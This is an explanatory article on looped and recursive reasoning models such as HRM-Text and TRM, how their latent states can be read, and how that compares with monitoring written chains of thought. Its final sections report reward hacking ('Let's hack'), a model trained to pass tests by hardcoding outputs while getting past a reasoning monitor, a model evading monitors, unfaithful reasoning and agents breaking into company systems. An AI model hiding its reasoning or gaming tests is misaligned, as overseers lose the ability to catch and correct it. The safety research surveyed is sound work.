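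The new objective probably helps partly by training the model to answer in the right form. BoolQ, another of the benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions. The plain transformer scored 39.9% on it before the change of objective, worse than random guessing, and 76.6% afterwards. Its understanding of the passages is unlikely to have improved that much.

Results from the two older looped models in the comparison, Huginn and Ouro, also suggest that looping isn't the main cause. They scored 12.6% and 22.4% on MATH, although each used over a hundred times HRM-Text's compute. The plain transformer with HRM-Text's objective and mask scored 48.4%.

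Still, the recurrence does help, and a larger network doesn't provide the same benefit for the same compute. A plain transformer with 3 billion parameters, at about the same compute, scored 75.7% on GSM8K and 56.7% on MMLU. Tripling the parameters thus barely changed the GSM8K score of the 1-billion-parameter transformer, while recurrence added nine points. That 1-billion-parameter transformer also had 170 billion tokens of training to use up its share of the compute, nearly three times as many as HRM-Text. (If those came from the same 40 billion unique tokens, it saw each about four times on average, and repeated text teaches a model less than new text.)

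The hierarchy may be more useful for language than it was for puzzles, where single networks did as well as HRM's two modules or better. When Wang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter TRM, training was unstable and the model reached only 67.6% on GSM8K. They think this was because its loop was shorter. Each TRM call uses all the weights, while each HRM call uses half, so they gave TRM half as many calls as HRM-Text to match the compute. At 0.6 billion parameters they kept the loop at full length, and TRM trained well. It matched HRM on GSM8K (78.5% against 78.4%) but used about twice the compute. At these sizes, separate modules look like a way to save compute. It is not yet known whether a shared network with a full-length loop would be stable at a billion parameters.

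Wang and colleagues also looked for signs that HRM-Text uses its depth. They used the logit lens, which converts the states at each layer into predictions of the next token, and measured how far each prediction was from the final one. In plain transformers and ordinary looped ones, the predictions settled fairly early, while HRM-Text's kept changing in the deep layers. This is consistent with the idea that the late calls improve the prediction, but a prediction can also change late without getting better, so the higher scores are stronger evidence.

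### What the training data contained

Teacher models wrote many of the responses that HRM-Text learned from. Wang and colleagues label much of their mathematical and reasoning data as synthetic. Nvidia researchers made OpenMathInstruct 2 by having Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write solutions to the training problems of GSM8K and MATH and then invent similar problems. The solutions in OpenThoughts2 and AceReason come largely from DeepSeek R1. SYNTH consists of synthetic questions and answers based on Wikipedia.

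HRM-Text learned from text that much larger models wrote, which enthusiasts have tended to pass over. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *HuggingFace CEO力荐，Bengio团队也押注* (2026), stresses that HRM-Text is neither a fine-tuned version of an existing model nor a product of distillation, the practice of training a small model to imitate a larger one. It wasn't fine-tuned, since its weights started out random. But it avoided distillation only in the narrow sense, in which the small model copies the teacher's probabilities for each token. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, some 38,000 times HRM-Text's total, and the $1,472 figure includes none of that compute.

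The plain transformers in the ablation learned from the same kind of data as HRM, so the teacher models can't explain HRM's lead over them. The teachers could explain a good part of its lead over Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on maths, although those models also had larger teachers. So the results don't show that someone could reach these scores for $1,500 if large models didn't exist.

HRM-Text's training data was also unusually focused on the kinds of tasks in the tests. FLAN, one of its main sources, rewrites existing language tasks as instructions and includes the official training questions for DROP, BoolQ and HellaSwag, three of the benchmarks in the comparison. Training on these questions is legitimate, and the other models may well have seen them too, but probably as a tiny part of trillions of tokens. HRM-Text is therefore somewhat specialized, like TRM, though it covers a much broader range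 of tasks.

HRM-Text's training data also includes up to a million puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a thousand times as many as HRM had. This shouldn't affect the published comparison, which doesn't include Sudoku. But if HRM-Text can solve Sudokus, that wouldn't be evidence that reasoning learned from language transfers to puzzles.

Wang and colleagues checked for contamination by searching the training data for passages that match test questions word for word. They found a statistically significant effect only on DROP, and only when they counted matches of 13 tokens rather than 20. About 38% of the DROP questions overlapped noticeably with the training data. HRM-Text scored 81.1% on the clean questions and 82.3% overall, so contamination explains little of its DROP score. This search can't find paraphrases, which matters because teachers have written many variations on benchmark problems.

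Wang and colleagues trained HRM-Text on worked solutions, many of which they labelled as chain of thought, although the same article in 量子位 says that the model doesn't rely on explicit chain-of-thought data. They deleted the long passages that reasoning models write between special "think" markers before those solutions, because they wanted HRM-Text to rely on its internal computation. According to Sapient Intelligence, adding the labels for synthetic and chain-of-thought text to a prompt makes the model answer many maths problems step by step, and the company recommends this setting for maths. HRM-Text therefore reasons in its latent state before each token and can also reason in the tokens it writes.

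Sapient Intelligence acknowledges several limits of HRM-Text. The model is not a chat assistant, is mostly limited to English, and handles at most 4,096 tokens at a time. Its step-by-step answers are uneven and worse than those of instruction-tuned models of similar size. Its training data included no code datasets, and it scored in the low single digits on coding tests, though outside developers raised its scores to between 40 and 50 by fine-tuning it on about a billion tokens of code.

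### Tests by other groups and at larger sizes

The closest thing to an outside replication is *LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Baidu and several universities. They pretrained their own looped model, with 1 billion parameters, using HRM-Text's code and data recipe plus 15 billion tokens of their own, and then trained it to answer questions about images. For comparison, they trained two plain transformers of about 4 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, which took 17% and 21% more compute. The looped model beat both on five of eight image benchmarks and lost to both on the other three, mostly by small margins. So the recipe works outside Sapient, and on these tests looping made up for having about a quarter as many parameters. The tests all involve images, so they don't check HRM-Text's maths scores.

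LoopVL also doesn't improve when it runs for longer, whereas the puzzle networks can often solve more Sudokus that way. It was trained with two cycles, and on MMStar, a test of image understanding, it scored 63.5% with two cycles, 58.2% with three and 24.0% with four. With one cycle, most of its answers were unreadable. Its loop behaves more like a fixed stack of layers than like a process that can stop early or continue until it has an answer.

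Wang and colleagues didn't train an HRM-Text larger than 1 billion parameters, and they leave open whether its efficiency would hold at larger sizes. A systematic study of looped language models gives a reason for caution. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models that ran the same block of layers one, two, four or eight times. They kept the effective depth fixed, so a model with more loops had fewer distinct layers. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

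*L* = *E* + *A*(*N*₁ + *r*^*φ* · *N*₂)^−*α* + *B* · *D*^−*β*

*N*₁ is the number of weights used once per token, *N*₂ is the number inside the loop, *r* is the number of times the loop runs, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The important one is *φ*. If *φ* were 1, running a block again would be as good as adding a new block, and if *φ* were 0, running it again would add nothing.

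They found a *φ* of 0.46. At that value, running a block four times takes four times the compute of running it once but helps only as much as 4^0.46, or about 1.9, distinct blocks. In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters predicts text as well as a plain one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as a plain one with a billion. The disadvantage persisted in a larger test at about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, within a factor of three of HRM-Text's compute. Training through only the last few loops, as HRM-Text does, lowered *φ* to 0.38. Adding parallel paths between the loops raised it to 0.65, so the value depends on the design.

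This is hard to reconcile with HRM-Text's ablation, in which recurrence gave better results at equal compute. Part of the reason for the difference is that the two studies measured different things. Schwethelm and colleagues measured how well models predict educational web text, and they cite earlier comparisons in which looped models were worse at prediction and factual recall but as good or better on reasoning tests. HRM-Text's advantage in maths fits that pattern, but its four-point lead over the 3-billion-parameter transformer on MMLU does not. That lead may have more to do with HRM's particular design or the small amount of training data.

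*Parcae* (2026) reaches a conclusion more favourable to looping by fixing the number of parameters as well as the compute. A plain model can then use spare compute only to train on more tokens, while a looped model can divide it between tokens and loops. At 140 and 370 million parameters, dividing it gave the lower loss. The two studies are compatible, since looping helps a developer with little memory, for example on a phone, while one who has room for more parameters would get better text prediction by adding layers.

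The largest recent test of looping in a released language model is Inkling 2 Mini, from the company Thinking Machines. It runs the middle 12 of its 24 layers three times, and uses only a small part of its 26.4 billion parameters for each token. It has no fast and slow modules, so it isn't an HRM. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes a research version trained with varying numbers of loops. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, this version kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with. So the ability to benefit from extra loops can carry over to language, and varying the number of loops in training probably preserves it. More loops also helped with long documents, but not with factual knowledge, which Thinking Machines says depends mostly on the total number of parameters.

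In an outside evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives Inkling 2 Mini 20 points on a general index of ability. Qwen3.8 27B, a model without a loop, has the same score but uses about 2.8 times as much compute at test time. Much of this difference must come from Inkling using few of its parameters for each token, which models without a loop can also do, so the comparison doesn't show how much the loop itself helps. GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, scored 28 at a quarter of the cost per task.

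Looping hasn't replaced written reasoning in Inkling 2 Mini either. Artificial Analysis found that the model produced an average of about 152,000 output tokens per task, 38% more than Qwen3.8 27B, which got the same score.

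## What can be read from the latent state

A looped language model still outputs tokens that people can read, but HRM and TRM output nothing before the answer, so anyone who wants to know how they reached it has to look at the latent state. Trained copies of both models are free to download, and a researcher can stop the loop at any point and copy out every number in that state, but it is hard to work out what the numbers represent.

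### Decoding the answer early

The answer state is the easiest part to read, because the output layer can turn *y* into a grid after any refinement step. The bottom right box of the example Sudoku, as Jolicoeur-Martineau decoded it, shows how much less *z* gives away:

```
clues       y decoded    z decoded
. . 4       6 2 4        6 6 4
. 1 .       3 1 8        3 6 6
. 5 7       9 5 7        6 6 4
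```

The decoded *y* is correct. The decoded *z* has six 6s and contradicts three of the four clues.

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's state at intermediate steps. Only zH maps onto digits, so they ran the slow module once more on the current states and decoded the result into a grid. Each grid is therefore roughly the answer HRM would give if it stopped there. In a maze, the first grids mark several possible routes at once. Blocked and roundabout routes then disappear, leaving a rough path that later steps refine. In Sudoku, rule-breaking digits come and go, which looked to them like depth-first search, a method that follows one guess until it hits a contradiction and then backs up to the last choice. On an ARC task, the grid approaches the answer through small changes, with little backtracking.

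Such sequences show which parts of an answer HRM produces early and when it discards a wrong answer, but not why it makes any change. If a 3 in one grid becomes a 5 in the next, the network may have detected a clash in that column or responded to a change elsewhere, and the grids look the same either way. Wang and colleagues leave open which algorithm HRM uses.

A decoded grid also shows only the highest-scoring digit for each cell. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, measured how much information this discards. For each blank cell, they kept TRM's *k* highest-scoring digits, then used a conventional search to find a legal grid among them. The share of puzzles solved barely changed with *k* up to 3, but rose by 22.3 percentage points with *k* = 4. So for about a fifth of the puzzles, TRM's grid was wrong even though every correct digit was among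 its top four. The search contributed to this gain, since it could solve any of these puzzles from the clues alone if it had all nine digits to choose from.

### Smooth on average, sudden in each puzzle

Averaged over many Sudokus, HRM's error falls a little with each refinement step. But Ren and Liu found that on single puzzles, the error dropped quickly at first, stayed level for many steps, and then fell abruptly to zero.

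These two observations are compatible. If 1,000 puzzles each go from wrong to right in one jump, some at step 3 and others at step 12, the average curve slopes gently even though no single puzzle's curve does.

Ren and Liu tracked HRM's state itself using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They used it to plot the state as a point moving in two dimensions. On some puzzles the point reached the solution within a few steps. On others it hovered around one spot for a long time and then jumped to the solution. Failures also took two forms. The point wandered or oscillated without settling, or it settled at a spot that decoded to a wrong grid.

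Ren and Liu call such a spot a spurious fixed point. They started HRM from many places on the map for one puzzle and found a correct and a wrong attractor with a clear boundary between them. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two steps when it started nearer the correct attractor, but stayed at the wrong one for many steps or permanently when it started nearer to that.

They have a partial explanation for why the wrong spot holds the state. It involves counting the conflicts in the decoded grid:

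*E* = sum over all rows, columns and boxes, and all digits, of max(count − 1, 0)

A legal grid has an *E* of 0. The jumbled box decoded from *z* would add 6 by itself, five for the surplus 6s and one for the second 4. *E* rose slightly on the way from the wrong attractor to the correct one before it fell to 0, so a process that only ever reduced conflicts would stay at the wrong attractor. Ren and Liu think it is too early to say that HRM minimises anything like *E*, and a map of one puzzle couldn't show that it does.

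The evidence for the jump itself is stronger, because Krishna and colleagues found it in a different model and in many more puzzles. They ran TRM on 1,000 very hard Sudokus and aligned the runs by the step at which each first produced the solution. In puzzles that the version with attention needed more than 16 steps to solve, the answer state typically changed by 24% of its size in the step before the solution and by 88% in the step that produced it. In 99.3% of these puzzles, the change in the solving step was the largest up to that point. Earlier steps often changed digits too, but they moved the state much less. Once the puzzle was solved, the movement fell to less than a tenth of its earlier level.

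Rodrigues and Kang nevertheless describe HRM as performing "constraint-aware iterative refinement". They cite two results: the number of wrong cells falls steadily over 16 steps, and stopping the updates to zH early reduces accuracy more than stopping them late. Both results are averages over hundreds of puzzles, so they would look the same whether the model's answer to each puzzle improved gradually or jumped at a different step for each puzzle. For hard Sudokus, the evidence from single puzzles favours a quick early improvement, followed by a plateau and then a jump. Mazes and ARC tasks fit neither description well, since the models make most of their progress on them in the first step.

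### Stuck or unfinished

In *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, Efstathiou and Balwani (2026) conclude that a network with a wrong grid after 16 refinement steps is stuck, rather than in need of more time. In their tests on Sudoku-Extreme, TRM formed a hypothesis early, and its state then moved towards a low point that depended on where it had started. Failed runs levelled off at stable attractors with high error and stopped exploring.

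Krishna and colleagues tested this by running TRM for 512 steps without retraining it. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the version without it. The attention version later solved 283 of the 408 puzzles it had failed at step 16, half of them only after step 62. It lost a solution it had already found on only 16 of 875 puzzles, and it recovered all 16.

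TRM's behavior on the puzzles it never solved is harder to reconcile with a stable attractor. On these puzzles, its states were still changing substantially at step 512, and small disturbances to them tended to grow.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the two groups measured. The error can stay level while the state keeps moving, for example around a loop. Efstathiou and Balwani themselves found that the internal features became roughly periodic, and Sghaier and colleagues saw TRM's state circle within a bad basin. "Stuck" may then mean that the state stays within a region rather than settling at a single point. That still doesn't explain why most of the runs that looked like failures at step 16 were solved later. How much waiting helps depends on the puzzles, though, since extra steps helped very little on the logic puzzles that Sghaier and colleagues used.

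An observer who can't interpret *z* can judge whether the network is still computing by how much *z* changes at each step. At step 16, *z* typically changed by 2.5% per step on puzzles that the attention version had already solved, and by 76% on those it would solve later. But the observer can't tell whether more steps will lead to a solution, because the states at step 16 looked much alike for puzzles that TRM solved later and those it never solved.

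A latent state that has settled can still be sensitive to small changes, as Krishna and colleagues found by nudging settled states. A nudge in the direction the state was already moving usually shrank. In the version with attention, a nudge in the most sensitive direction first grew about 28-fold, then shrank to roughly a tenth of its original size after 16 steps. In the version without attention, it was still nearly twice its original size after 16 steps.

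The choice of test puzzles also matters. Ge and colleagues confirmed on Sudoku-Extreme that HRM's answers remain stable, so they missed the instability that Ren and Liu found on nearly solved puzzles.

### Guessing or reasoning

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM resembles guessing more than reasoning. Their practical argument is that it does much better with more attempts:

| Version of HRM | Sudoku-Extreme |
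|---|---|
| As published | 55.0% |
| Vote over 10 saved copies from one training run | 64.2% |
| Vote over versions of the puzzle with the digits relabelled | 73.2% |
| Both votes | 85.4% |
| Both votes, with partly solved puzzles added to training | 96.9% |

Each vote counts only the attempts in which HRM's halting signal indicated that it had finished. Ren and Liu argue that someone who deliberately works through a problem gains little from repeated attempts, so a large gain suggests guessing.

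That inference is weak as it stands because, as Jolicoeur-Martineau points out, language models that reason in text also become more reliable when one takes the most common of several answers. The relabelling result is better evidence. HRM was trained on relabelled puzzles, which keep the same logic, yet it often solves one version of a puzzle and fails another, so success seems to depend a good deal on where the state starts.

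HRM does more than guess. The example Sudoku has 56 blank cells and so more than 10⁵³ possible fillings. Random guesses would never hit the right one, but HRM gets close within a few steps. It is more like local search, a standard family of algorithms that start from a rough answer, reduce its conflicts, and start again somewhere else when they get stuck. HRM does something like the first two steps, and the votes supply the fresh starts. Efstathiou and Balwani got a similar benefit in TRM by adding noise to the initial answer and making more attempts. Corbett, Sood and colleagues describe this statistically in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, where an ordinary run follows one path, without noise, out of many that the network could take.

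This picture is also evidence against depth-first search. HRM can stay close to the same wrong grid for most of its run, but a systematic search doesn't return to a branch it has ruled out.

Whether a search that depends on a lucky start counts as reasoning is largely a question of definition. It matters more to an observer that there may be no list of deductions to recover. A person who solves a Sudoku can justify each digit by pointing to earlier ones. If most of the correct grid appears in a single refinement step, the decoded grids contain no such order. The order might still exist within the step, since each step of TRM contains 21 network calls, but Ren and Liu, like Krishna and colleagues, compared states only between steps.

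### Scoring a single step

Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, offer a way to judge each step by its effect on the answer. They borrow it from reinforcement learning, where a policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and policy improvement means changing those probabilities so that the expected reward doesn't fall. In TRM, the actions are the digits that could go in a cell. Decoding the answer state before and after a step gives two sets of probabilities, and every digit *a* gets a score:

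*A*(*a*) = log *p*new(*a*) − log *p*old(*a*)

Each digit's score is the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. Moving slightly from the old probabilities toward the new ones reduces the error exactly when the correct digit's score is above the average score, weighted by the old probabilities. For example, if the correct digit is 7, a step might raise it from 30% to 60%, lower 5 from 60% to 30% and leave 2 at 10%. The scores are then 0.69 for 7, −0.69 for 5 and 0 for 2, and their weighted average is 0.3 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.69 = −0.21. The score for 7 is above this average, so the step helps. Asadulaev and colleagues call steps that contribute nothing "dead compute".

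The title of their paper overstates what this shows. Any two successive guesses have scores of this kind, whether they come from a gradual refinement, a jump or a mistake. Asadulaev and colleagues call the step an improvement because they assume that the probabilities after it belong to a better answer, but training may not make that true. The test also requires the correct digit, so it can't be used on a problem whose answer is unknown. They say they aren't trying to interpret the latent representation, and their account doesn't settle the dispute over guessing.

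This led Asadulaev and colleagues to a training method that makes the intermediate answers more predictable. They gave each of six refinement steps its own target, rather than training every step toward the finished grid. Each target was a copy of the answer with some cells masked or replaced, with fewer cells altered at each successive step. Their method called the network 18 times per answer, compared with 336 for TRM. It scored 40.0% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40.4% for their own run of the full TRM and 27.1% for a TRM with equally short cycles. On Sudoku, where they kept TRM's full amount of computation, the method reached the same final accuracy as TRM but learned more slowly.

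An observer of such a network knows roughly how complete each grid should be, but the order in which the cells fill in is not informative, because the damage is random. Asadulaev and colleagues mention that a puzzle-solving program could supply the targets, so that each step would correspond to an actual deduction. They didn't try this, but it is the most direct proposal in this literature for making the steps legible. The slower learning on Sudoku suggests that it might have a drawback.

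### Looking for the parts that matter

Decoded grids and movement leave out most of what a state contains. Rodrigues and Kang examined HRM more closely, using methods developed mainly for language models.

They first interfered with whole states. On Sudoku, they set zH to zero at a single step and measured the share of correct cells. The share fell by 6.8 percentage points when they did this at the first step and by 26.0 at the last. Stopping all updates to zH near the start lowered it by 9.1 points, while stopping updates to zL made almost no difference. They also used activation patching, which copies a state from one run into another. When they gave HRM the zH from a different puzzle, its output shifted toward that puzzle and even overwrote some of the printed clues. These results fit the idea that zH holds the current solution and zL holds temporary working material.

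The results for mazes were different. From the fourth step on, patching in another maze's zL destroyed 43% to 56% of the valid paths, while patching in its zH had little effect until the final step. The intermediate route therefore seems to be in zL, even though zH still matters for the output. An observer can't use the names "high-level" and "low-level" to decide which state to read, because the right one changes with the task.

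Rodrigues and Kang then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a state. A probe on zH at the last step predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the row, column or box rule. Whether that is a good score depends on how often the rules are broken. If a tenth of the cells were in violation, always answering "no" would score 90%. Probes on zL did equally well. Probes also predicted whether HRM had a given cell right, with an accuracy of 83.3% from zL and 82.5% from zH. So a working state can carry information about the puzzle even if the output layer turns it into nonsense.

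A probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To check, Rodrigues and Kang removed each probe's direction from the state. HRM's answers barely changed, and removing a random direction had about the same effect.

They interpret this as a gap between the information that can be read from the latent state and the information HRM uses. Redundancy could produce the same result. Wang and colleagues estimate that the trained zH spreads over about 90 dimensions. If HRM stores information about a broken rule in several of them, removing one would do little harm even if HRM uses that information.

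Sparse autoencoders were meant to do better. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a state as a combination of a few active features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has one clear meaning. Rodrigues and Kang trained lists of 1,024 to 4,096 features, removed 50 of them at a time, rebuilt the state and let HRM continue. The results are changes in percentage points:

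| Measure | 50 most active features removed | 50 random features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correct colours | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of the differences between the columns is statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang suspected that HRM's one-step gradient was the cause, so they trained another copy with backpropagation through time. Removing the most active features now lowered its Sudoku score by 29.64 points, but removing random ones lowered it by 29.63, so the choice of features again made no difference.

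Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the state, with no small set of features that matters most. But the near-identical figures could also come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the state, which introduces error whichever features are removed. If that error caused most of the damage, the two columns would match even if some features were important. Rodrigues and Kang also ranked features by how active they were, which they acknowledge may be the wrong ranking. The experiments show that these tools failed to find especially important parts of HRM, but such parts may still exist.

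Efstathiou and Balwani had more success with sparse autoencoders on TRM, but they used the features for a different purpose, to track when the state changes and when it begins to repeat. This doesn't require knowing what any single feature means.

### From puzzles to general models

These networks are unusually convenient to study. Krishna and colleagues ran each of their main analyses in about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. Every Sudoku has only one solution, so they could identify the exact step at which the network found it. Ren and Liu could also use the puzzle's fixed rules to measure how wrong a grid was.

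None of this carries over easily to a model that writes an essay or plans a purchase, because such tasks usually have no single correct output and no point at which they are plainly solved. Reading the state is also less necessary when answers can be checked, since anyone who doubts a Sudoku solution can check the grid. It would matter most for tasks whose answers can't be checked, but nobody has tested these methods on those tasks.

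Even among puzzles, the evidence is narrow, coming mostly from Sudoku and a handful of trained networks. Ren and Liu conjecture that their four patterns apply to most recursive models. Rodrigues and Kang studied only the 27-million-parameter HRM and say that models of other sizes may be organised differently.

Their negative results could be a bad sign for larger models. If the standard tools can't isolate what matters in a Sudoku solver with known answers, they seem unlikely to do so in a general system that reasons in its latent state. But Rodrigues and Kang suggest that HRM might be unusually hard to analyze, because the same 512 numbers per cell have to hold the clues, the constraints and the changing answer at every step. This may force the network to pack the information together more tightly than an ordinary language model would. A larger looped model would have more room, but it could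 have the same problem because it would also reuse its state at every step.

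## How this compares with reading a chain of thought

Reading a chain of thought requires no probes or sparse autoencoders, because the model writes its steps in words. Investigators relied on chains of thought in 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI broke into the company's own systems and those of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Gizmodo reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who led an investigation by the nonprofit Redwood Research, said a lack of written reasoning "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

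### Why safety researchers want models to write

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations made a joint case for monitoring the reasoning that models write out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that a transformer has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough, and that it often does so on easier tasks without needing to.

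Inside a transformer, results pass up from layer to layer. When the model processes a later token, each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it as input. So a chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers has to pass through the text. Because models learn from human writing, they mostly use words in their ordinary senses.

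Monitors have already caught misbehaviour by reading chains of thought. Some models wrote "Let's hack" when they were about to exploit a flaw in their training, and others wrote that they were transferring money because of instructions on a website.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring a chain of thought can miss harmful behavior, because some harmful acts need little reasoning and a model could write down only the innocent parts of a plan. They also warn that the advantage is easy to lose. Training that rewards only correct answers could make a model's language drift away from English, and training on the chain of thought itself could teach a model to write whatever looks good. New architectures could remove the need to write at all, and the paper cites work on Coconut and Huginn, two language models that loop. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability,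 publish the results, and document their reasons if they release a model without a readable chain of thought.

### Legible steps and faithful steps

A chain of thought can be legible but unfaithful. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass visible programming tests while getting past a monitor that read its reasoning. The model often described a general solution in terms anyone could follow, then submitted a program that simply contained the expected outputs. A faithful chain of thought can also be illegible, if the model reaches its answer through a private shorthand that readers can't understand.

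Models not trained to hide anything have similar gaps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which models followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and others in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task, as the 2025 paper would predict.

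A correct answer is weak evidence that the chain of thought is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the steps that should support an answer, judged by their meaning, with the steps that help to predict it. In tests on Qwen3-30B and other models, answers that depended more on unrelated steps tended to be less certain, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80, but they weren't consistently less accurate.

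Anwar and colleagues had an AI judge rate chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). They used the geometric mean of the two ratings as a monitorability score. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.79 on graduate-level science questions, and training it to write less lowered the score to 3.48. A score near 4 shows that the written steps are enough to reach the answer, but doesn't prove that the model used them.

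To repair such losses, they reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output. The program samples several chains of thought for the same prompt *x*. For a chain *z* that led to output *o*, the reward is

(1/length of *o*) × [log *P*(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log(average of *P*(*o* | *x*, *z*ₖ) over all sampled chains)]

Suppose the output is one token long and has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain, but 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after every chain, the reward would be zero, because a monitor would learn nothing about the output from reading the chain. A second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, so that it can't easily give its words private meanings.

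On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the monitorability lost when the writing was shortened and kept 80% of the reduction in length. In the programming experiment, a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught 37.4% of the cheats, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed most of the cheats, but the experiments show that training can restore some of the monitorability it has reduced.

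### Frontier models in 2026

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. The tests ask a model to solve a problem while reasoning in an unusual way, such as only in lowercase letters. Failing these tests is reassuring, because a model that can't change how it reasons on request probably can't disguise its reasoning either.

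GPT-6 Astra, which came out that September, is much better at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave models maths problems to solve with no chain of thought and expressed the results as a time horizon, which rates problems by how long they take a person. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute noted that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

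According to OpenAI, Astra's chains of thought are less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. In the sabotage tests, a purpose-built monitor that also saw Astra's actions missed almost nothing. But OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch a model that deliberately did badly on an evaluation.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning that it needs to write down, and infers that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, objects that written notes can help with a forbidden task without revealing it, just as a plotter's notebook might contain only train times. This objection seems right, and the 2025 paper made much the same point about plans whose incriminating parts are not written down.

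In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced the decline to several causes. Models reason better without a chain of thought when they predict text better or have certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. Much of the loss would therefore happen even if nobody built another looped model.

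### How much a token can carry

Each token a model writes can carry only a small fraction of the information its internal state can hold. If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. TRM's latent state *z* holds 41,472 numbers on a Sudoku. At 16 bits each, that is 663,552 bits, as much as about 40,000 tokens could carry.

These figures are capacities, and the actual content may be much smaller. The example Sudoku has 56 blank cells with nine possible digits each, so its solution takes at most 56 × log₂ 9 ≈ 178 bits, which would fit in 11 tokens. TRM's *z* can hold thousands of times as much, but nobody has measured how much of that capacity TRM uses.

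An ordinary transformer also stores far more than its words. For every token, each layer keeps two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens can look up. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers stores 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers per token, six times as many as in *z*, though many models share some of these numbers to save memory. This cache of keys and values grows as the model writes, while *z* stays the same size. A problem with many intermediate results could therefore exceed the capacity of a fixed latent state but not that of a written chain of thought.

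So how much a monitor misses depends less on how little information a token carries than on how many steps a model can take in sequence without writing. A larger cache doesn't raise that number, because each layer reads only the vectors cached at that same layer and passes its result upwards. The limit is still the number of layers, which is 96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. TRM repeatedly sends its latent state back to the first layer, and on a Sudoku it passes through 672 layers without producing a word.

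### Coconut, Huginn and Ouro

An ordinary language model turns its last vector into a token and uses that token as its next input. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024, uses the vector itself as the next input, so it can take many latent steps in a row before it writes anything. Hao and colleagues started by training GPT-2 on written solutions, then gradually replaced the written steps with latent ones, beginning with the first step.

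On GSM8K, Coconut, which reasons in latent steps, took 8.2 passes through the network per problem, while GPT-2 with a written chain of thought took 25.0. Coconut was less accurate, solving 34.1% of problems compared with 42.9%, but GPT-2 with no intermediate steps solved only 16.5%.

Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, repeats a block of layers within each token. Its first layers read the text, the middle block runs many times, and the last layers turn the result into a token. With 32 loops, each token passes through 132 layers. Training varied the number of loops at random and usually backpropagated through only the last eight. Huginn can stop looping once another pass barely changes its prediction, so it can use more computation on harder tokens. It did much better on school maths than the same model without the loop.

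Huginn still writes a token after each set of loops, which limits its latent reasoning. Geiping and colleagues found that it could also start each token from the previous token's final state, which would remove the limit, but they didn't show that this improved its answers.

Ouro also loops within each token, but only four times. In the comparison with HRM-Text, Ouro beat Olmo 3, a model five times its size, on MMLU and GSM8K but not on MATH.

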